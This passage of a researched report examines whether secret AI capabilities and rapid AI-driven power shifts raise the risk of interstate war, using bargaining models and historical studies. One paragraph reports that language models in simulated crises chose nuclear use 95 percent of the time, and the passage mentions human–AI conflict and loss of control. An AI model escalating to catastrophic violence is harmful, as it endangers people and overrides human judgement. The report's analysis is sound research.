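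Owners usually know a little more about their systems than their rivals do. If B's private tests suggest an 80 percent chance that its system works, while A assumes 50 percent, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.03. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range of deals that both prefer to war shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.17.

Better testing could therefore increase the risk of war. In the model by Gibilisco and colleagues, a state has private information to fight over if it can easily learn its own strength, but not if learning it is too difficult. The Belfer group recommends stress-testing military AI under simulated combat. This would prevent accidents, but if each state keeps its results to itself, it would also create the kind of private information that secret alliances provided. Sharing the results would avoid this problem, but it would also show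 the enemy where the system fails.

The case in the last row of the table is the most worrying because it produces as much optimism as a secret alliance, even though each side knows that the other has a system. It could arise from honest private tests, or because both governments overrate their own technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects this overconfidence to be common early in a technology's life. Later, people can underrate the technology instead, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they distrusted repeating rifles that were ready for use. A government that underrates its own weapons will settle for less than it could win.

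If overconfidence is the main danger, the historical evidence on secret alliances is a poor guide to AI, because governments with secret allies had real promises to count on. Schub's work on unjustified certainty in Washington is more relevant.

### What outsiders learned from the war on Iran

Some military AI is clearly usable. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. AI Frontiers reports that Iran also used AI to track and target everything from tankers to helicopters. Much of the fighting consisted of Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them.

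A foreign observer could learn from this which tasks the United States gives to AI and at what scale. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 360 a day.

The observer could not tell how much of that was due to AI. If the same planners could have managed 300 strikes a day without it, AI added a fifth. If they could have managed only 100, it more than tripled their output. The public total would be the same either way. A strike count also doesn't show how many strikes hit their intended targets, and both sides often had to work out whether a target had been destroyed or needed to be struck again. Iran was also much weaker than the United States, so the war is little guide to how the same tools would perform against an enemy that could jam them, deceive them or destroy the computers they run on.

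Another difference is that a secret alliance is exposed once the ally joins a war, while an AI system can keep improving after its first use. The United States can continue to improve the targeting tools it used in Iran, so what China learned about them in the spring of 2026 may soon be out of date.

It is less certain whether a government can count on using the best models. In the United States private companies build them, and *Foreign Policy* mentions a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, partly over autonomous weapons. A government that depends on a company for part of its strength is in much the same position as one that depends on an ally. Researchers have counted how often allies keep their promises in war, but no comparable record exists for software suppliers.

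### Will AI make rivals easier to read?

Pruet and colleagues expect AI to expose secrets, but they think it could at the same time make new ones harder to find. They distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet decided about a war plan, from technological ones, such as a trick of physics used in a weapon. AI might infer social secrets from patterns in people's behavior, without a spy or a leak. It might rediscover technological secrets independently, as academic researchers did with an encryption method that British intelligence had kept secret for years. New secrets could be harder to find because a state could make important advances inside a small data center, with nothing for an adversary to observe.

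A related hope is that AI could make military predictions. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, cites reports that contractors working with American special forces had tested AI for predicting attacks. The Belfer group imagines future systems that predict the outcomes of military engagements "with extreme precision".

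Prediction alone wouldn't remove private information. In the worked example from the first section, A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that B is weak and puts B's chance of winning at 0.46. A flawless computer with the same evidence would also calculate 0.46. A strong B that entered its own secrets into an identical computer would get 0.7. The two estimates would differ because they were based on different information, which is also why the governments disagree. They would match only if A's computer could discover whether B is strong or weak.

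If AI did discover B's hidden strength, the benefit would depend on whether B realized. Everyone knows that satellites are overhead, which is part of why Early and Gartzke expect them to keep the peace, but an inference made inside a data center leaves no trace. B might keep demanding terms based on a strength that A had already discovered and countered, which is the situation Chadefaux described. Rivals will also try to corrupt each other's evidence. According to AI Frontiers, recent Chinese wargames have prepared for battles in which AI systems distort what the other side perceives.

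Other researchers expect AI to make a state's *resolve* harder to judge. Erskine and Miller point out that governments predict one another's behaviour by assuming that people, with human fears and restraint, will make the decisions. That assumption becomes less reliable as leaders depend more on recommendations from machines. One contributor to the special issue imagines an autonomous submarine that fails to understand a warning shot, so that the shot helps to start a war instead of preventing one. McCauley (2026) argues in *Promise or peril?*, published by both the British Academy and the Carnegie Endowment, that AI decision aids could change how leaders weigh the use of violence and could lower the threshold for war.

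These arguments are plausible, but only some of them concern private information. If a government can't predict what its own system will recommend, it has no secret knowledge of its resolve to hide, and both sides are uncertain. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model to analyse a conflict between humanity and AI itself. Goldstein expects information failures partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. This difficulty also applies to rival states, but it could leave both of them equally ignorant.

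### Is any of this based on data about conflict?

None of these arguments is based on data about when states fight. Pruet and colleagues drew on interviews with senior security officials and other experts. Erskine and Miller assume that AI will increasingly shape decisions to go to war, a premise they call "speculative". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that no empirical evidence settles the competing claims about AI and nuclear stability.

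The available measurements don't show whether a government with a hidden advantage in AI is more likely to end up in a crisis. Epoch AI measured hacking skill, and METR measured the pace of research. An experiment in the Cambridge special issue tested what makes American officers trust AI in strategic decisions. In simulated crises at King's College London, language models used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, which may be a reason not to put them in charge of a crisis.

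To repeat Bas and Schub's test, researchers would need dated records of what each state knew about its own AI and what its rival believed at the time. The two versions of Anthropic's August report come close to a record of the first kind, but only for one company in one month. Records of what rivals believed are in the files of foreign intelligence services. Only a few countries build leading models, just as only a few had spy satellites before 1995, so even complete records would cover only a handful of pairs of states.

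## What do the historical estimates imply for AI-driven shifts in power?

The historical estimates suggest that hidden AI capabilities could make disputes between states more likely, but they are not enough to calculate the probability of a war over AI. The studies of secret alliances also don't cover the case that worries many analysts of AI and war, where a state attacks because it expects its rival to become much stronger soon. Researchers have studied that case mainly through nuclear programs and changes in visible power.

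### How rivalry over AI differs from secret diplomacy

An estimate from one setting is a good guide to another only if the cause works the same way in both and the conditions that strengthen or weaken its effect are similar. Bas and Schub's odds ratio of about 1.6 is an average for pairs of states between 1816 and 1923, when no state had nuclear weapons.

An average from the nineteenth century does not reflect the effects of nuclear weapons, which may change which states fight and how. Disputes have continued in the nuclear era. In the data that Beck, King and Zeng (2000) used for 1947 to 1989 in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, a new dispute began in 4.1 percent of dyad-years among neighbours and pairs that included a major power. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) tested the idea that nuclear-armed states are more willing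 to fight with conventional weapons when the nuclear balance between them is stable, and found that several measures of stability were associated with a substantially higher chance of conventional conflict. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* uses a formal model in which a conventional war can turn nuclear by accident. In that model, the nuclear era is more peaceful overall, but the conflicts that do occur may be more aggressive and decisive.

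It is also unclear which of the two estimates in Bas and Schub's study to apply to hidden technology. In the previous section's example, a secret AI system that its owner was sure would work raised the sum of the two sides' estimates from 1.0 to 1.1. That increase raises the odds of a dispute by 62 percent under the yes-or-no measure of optimism, but by only about 4 percent under the measure that uses the sum itself, which has a coefficient of 0.38. Neither figure covers the case of an owner who doesn't know how well the system works.

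The effect of secret allies on the risk of war also depends on whether they change the share of disputes that become wars, which is unknown. Gibler and Little's *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001* reports that some recorded disputes are really protests by one government at another's treatment of its private citizens. Those cases have different causes, and including them biases most analyses. Suppose 4 percent of disputes become wars. If secret allies don't change that share, they raise the yearly risk of war from about 0.11 to 0.17 percent. With the same increase in disputes, the risk falls to 0.09 percent if they halve the share and rises to 0.34 percent if they double it.

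Finally, a treaty could stay secret and in force for years, while AI capabilities change within months. If a hidden lead lasts three months before rivals learn of it or catch up, a rise in risk of 1.6 percentage points a year adds only about 0.4 points over that period. A country that keeps replacing one hidden lead with another could face the higher risk all year, unless its rivals allow for hidden leads.

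### Why the baseline matters

Even if the odds ratio applied to AI, its effect would depend on how likely the two states already were to have a dispute. The table applies an odds ratio of 1.62 to three yearly risks of a dispute.

| Yearly risk without hidden strength | Yearly risk with it | Average wait for one extra dispute | Risk over ten years, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | about 1,600 years | 1.0% and 1.6% |
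| 2.7% | 4.3% | about 63 years | 24% and 36% |
| 10% | 15% | about 19 years | 65% and 81% |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. The middle row is Bas and Schub's own result, and the others apply the same odds ratio to a pair of states with almost nothing to fight about and to a pair of active rivals. The yearly risk depends more on which row applies than on the sampling error in the odds ratio. For a pair with a 10 percent baseline, Bas and Schub's interval for that ratio gives a yearly risk of roughly 12 to 19 percent.

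The last row may be the most relevant to the United States and China, but it is also the least certain, because an effect measured across all pairs of states may not hold for the most dangerous ones. Beck, King and Zeng proposed that most causes of conflict have tiny effects on most pairs and large effects on the few at risk of war. For example, the chance of war between Swaziland and St. Lucia would hardly change if both became slightly less democratic, but the chance of war between Iran and Iraq might drop dramatically if both became slightly more democratic.

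An ordinary logit model allows for some of this, as the table shows, but it assumes that the odds ratio is the same for everyone. Beck and colleagues compare the situation to a survey on a rare disease in which a healthy lifestyle protects mainly the people at high risk. A researcher who averages over the whole sample will find a weak effect, because most people would never have caught the disease.

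They tested the idea with a neural network, which can combine many S-shaped curves where a logit model has only one, so the effect of each factor can depend on all the others. They fitted both models to disputes from 1947 to 1985 and then tried to predict those of 1986 to 1989. Logit gave no pair of countries a risk above 50 percent, so it predicted none of the 84 disputes. The neural network predicted 14 of them. It also predicted about 14 that didn't happen, so about half of the disputes it forecast occurred.

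In the neural network model, a large change in the balance of power could raise or lower the chance of a dispute by more than 50 percentage points for pairs of states already at high risk. The year after a dispute, the chance of another was almost 80 percent, compared with less than 25 percent in the logit model, and it took about a decade to fall close to zero. The baseline risk for two rivals can therefore change a great deal within a few years of a crisis.

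Critics disputed the method more than the idea. De Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski (2003) argued that neural networks had few clear advantages over logit for this kind of data. Beck, King and Zeng (2004) rejected that argument in *Theory and Evidence in International Conflict* and noted that their critics' results were consistent with the claim about high-risk pairs.

If secret allies work the same way, the last row of the table is too low. Suppose one in ten of the pairs in Bas and Schub's data ordinarily had a 10 percent risk and the rest had a 1.9 percent risk, for an average of 2.7 percent. If secret allies mattered only to the dangerous pairs, the risk for those pairs would have to rise to 26 percent, not 15, to produce the average of 4.3 percent. But nobody has tested this for secret allies, and it is just as possible that the dangerous pairs already suspected each other of hiding something.

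### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

Bas and Schub measured strength that a state already had. A state may also go to war over strength its rival doesn't have yet, which Fearon described as a commitment problem. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War (2015)* tests this with a statistical forecast of each state's future power, because preventive war depends partly on what leaders expect. The higher a state's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. The forecast is still a stand-in for leaders' expectations, and it can include only kinds of power that researchers can measure.

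The risk of preventive war also depends on how unequal the two states are to begin with. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that a smaller shift is enough to cause a preventive war when the declining state is much stronger, partly because attacking a weak country costs less and partly because the result is more certain. An earlier version of the study tested this on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programs. The estimated chance of preventive conflict was 16 percent for a pair as equal as Egypt and Iraq, and about 21 percentage points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq in the 1990s. Schub concludes that the United States and China could get through a fairly large shift in power without war. But AI might cause a shift larger than any in the data. States also don't start nuclear programs at random, so other differences between these pairs could explain some of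 the gap in estimated risk.

The harm from a nuclear war should also discourage a preventive attack. In the first section's example of a commitment problem, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The war's harm to B equaled only a tenth of what the prize yields in a year. B values the future enough that owning the prize forever is worth ten years' yield, so a 0.7 chance of winning it is worth seven. B could instead take the whole prize this year and accept whatever A offers later. If war would harm B by more than six years' yield, B does better not to attack, even if A later takes everything. A nuclear war would easily do that much harm, but leaders might hope to sabotage or bomb a few data centers without starting one.

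### When a rival might be arming in secret

When arming can be kept secret, a state that fears a future shift in power can end up attacking a rival that isn't arming, according to *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), a formal study of states that choose whether to arm. Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not from economic growth. If everyone can see such an investment, a state doesn't make it, because it knows its rival would attack. If the investment might go unseen, the state may make it, and its rival may attack on suspicion.

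As a simplified example, suppose A has 0.4 of a prize and B has 0.6, matching their chances of winning a war. A can give up 0.05 to arm, which would raise its chance of winning to 0.7 and let it demand 0.7 of the prize. If B attacks before A has finished, the old odds apply and each side loses 0.1. That leaves B with 0.5, better than the 0.3 it would have if A finished arming. B therefore attacks whenever it detects that A is arming. If B detects nothing, it has to guess whether A is arming.

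| Chance that B detects arming | How often A arms | Chance of war | Chance that B attacks an A that isn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 25% | 40% | 78% | 45% |

When B would probably notice A arming, A doesn't arm, and B has no reason to attack. Detection doesn't have to be perfect to deter A. In the second row, B attacks half the time when it sees nothing, and 40 percent of the wars are mistakes. In the third row, A arms less often because B is so quick to attack, but war is more common and most wars are mistakes.

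A state attacked over suspected hidden capabilities can be exactly as weak as it claims, unlike a state with a secret ally. For example, the United States said it invaded Iraq in 2003 to stop weapons programs, but Iraq no longer had them.

Bas and Coe model the same problem over time. One state works on nuclear weapons while another monitors it imperfectly and attacks only when the weapons seem almost ready. The timing of both the program's advances and the observer's discovery of them depends on chance, so the result can be a surprise nuclear weapon, a crisis over suspected progress or a mistaken preventive war. They also report empirical evidence consistent with the model.

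Transparency could be less helpful for AI than for a weapons program. Companies develop AI mainly to make money, so a country that held back would give up more than military power. In the example, suppose AI also brings A an economic gain of 0.2 that would survive an attack. A then gets 0.45 by going ahead, even if B is certain to notice and attack, compared with 0.4 by holding back, so there would be a war even with full transparency. If the attack would destroy the gain, for instance by wrecking the data centers, the threat still deters A. Transparency might therefore keep the peace only if an attack could stop a rival's AI development for a long time, which is doubtful if other data centers could take over the work.

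### When doubt about the future prevents war

Doubt about a coming shift can also remove the reason to attack. Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift, but in Bas and Schub's *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), states have to estimate future shifts from their own and their rival's past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard ones. A state that suddenly gains an advantage has less reason to use it at once, because it can't be sure that the advantage will soon disappear.

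Suppose B's chance of winning has just jumped from 0.5 to 0.7. With the same costs and weight on the future as in the first section, B attacks if it puts the chance that A will recover next year above about 17 percent. Below that, A can prevent an attack with a concession, so peace depends on B being fairly confident that its advantage will last. A less patient government, which gives next year 0.7 of the weight of this one, would attack only if it put the chance of recovery above 71 percent.

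Both statistical tests of this argument support it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* analyzes power shifts and interstate wars. Dong (2024), in *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty*, measured how uncertain states would have been at the time about future military power, and found that large expected shifts did less to provoke war when they were harder to foresee. Both tests rely on researchers' reconstructions of what governments could have expected. Shifts that were hard to foresee may also have been unlikely, in which case governments were right not to fear them.

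Doubt leads to war in Debs and Monteiro's model and prevents it in Bas and Schub's, but the two results are compatible. B's decision depends on how large a shift it expects on average. Doubt lowers that average if B would otherwise be sure that a shift was coming, and raises it if B would otherwise be sure that A wasn't arming. With AI, the effect of doubt therefore depends on what leaders would believe without it. Evidence that progress is unpredictable might calm a government convinced that its rival will soon have superintelligence, but it might alarm one that expects little from AI.

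States could also try to limit the shift itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as over territory. Demilitarized zones and arms treaties are familiar examples. In a two-period version of the commitment problem, B attacks if

p₂ > [(1 + δ)p₁ + (1 − δ)c_B] / δ,

where the symbols mean the same as in Fearon's condition. If A's chance of winning is now 0.2, B's cost of war is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the limit is about 0.43. If A is heading for 0.7, it can keep the peace by giving up enough of its capabilities to stay below 0.43.

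For AI, the obvious thing to limit is computing power. Chadefaux's reasons why such deals fail apply strongly here. The same chips can serve customers or run cyberattacks, a third country might catch up while two rivals hold back, and domestic interests may oppose a limit. A state that is getting stronger can also stall. In one of Dong's models, it drags out negotiations, its rival can't tell deliberate delay from unavoidable delay, and the shift in power is complete before the rival acts. This keeps the peace but leaves the rival worse off. If a few months of AI progress matter, stalling for that long would be enough, so the rival has reason to distrust any offer to talk.

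### Who expects a preventive war over AI?

The argument for a high risk relies mainly on the commitment problem. A country that developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might become so strong that nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Its rivals would have little reason to believe any promise it made beforehand. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to attack AI projects that get too far ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this plan and recommends restraint, mutual assurances and making societies more resilient.

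In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) list factors that encourage preventive war and apply them to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the risk of preventive war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This agrees with Schub's result on unequal pairs, because a state with a monopoly would already be much stronger than its target.

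Their analysis also depends heavily on what leaders believe. A later version published by the research organization RAND, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive economic growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Debs and Monteiro's model supports the first possibility, while *Peaceful Uncertainty* supports the second.

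Chinese beliefs therefore matter. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI projects closely and says the United States probably can't keep their technical progress secret. That should make a mistaken attack less likely. The paper also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Chinese leaders may see what American companies are building but not expect it to change the balance of power much, which would give them little reason to attack.

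A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examines how AI might change the competitions in war between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offense and defense. It recommends, among other things, that the American military use AI for deception. If rivals did the same, each side would know less about the other's forces, which would make the informational explanation more relevant to future wars. A separate RAND paper proposes a strategy called AGI Rideout, which aims to make the United States resilient enough to survive a rival's progress without having to attack or win the race.

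None of these conclusions comes from data on AI and conflict. The report on future warfare is a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment. Another RAND report models the race to AGI as a choice about whether to speed up, with each state weighing the benefits of being first against the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could lead rivals to cooperate. Such models can show which assumptions lead to war, but they can't test whether those assumptions are true. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues) collects papers by Fearon and others, who discuss whether the greatest danger comes from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself.

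### Which findings carry over?

The direction of the secret-alliance result, that hidden strength makes war more likely, should carry over to any AI capability that is hidden from a rival, known to its owner and usable in a war. This expectation rests at least as much on the bargaining model as on Bas and Schub's data, because hostile intentions may explain part of their result. The direction of the findings on preventive war should carry over too. States that others expect to grow stronger are in more danger of being attacked, though somewhat less if their growth is hard to foresee.

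Evidence from nuclear programs applies only by analogy. Governments can pursue both nuclear weapons and military AI partly in secret, and rivals may fear the result before it exists. But a nuclear program has a recognizable goal, a working bomb, whereas AI improves continuously, and no single test would show that it was too late for a rival to attack. An attack could also set back a program that depended on one reactor more easily than an industry spread over many data centers. The finding that states are cautious when several outsiders could change the outcome of a war also applies only by analogy, because it concerns doubt about who would join the war rather than whether a weapon works.

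The historical percentages do not carry over to AI-driven shifts in power, because they depend on how common certain kinds of states and secrets were. This applies to the yearly risks of 2.7 and 4.3 percent, the share of disputes that secret allies explain, and the 21-point rise for unequal nuclear rivals. Any estimate for the United States and China must start with a judgment of how likely a dispute between them already is. Reasonable people could differ on that by a factor of ten, a far larger difference than an odds ratio of 1.6 would make.
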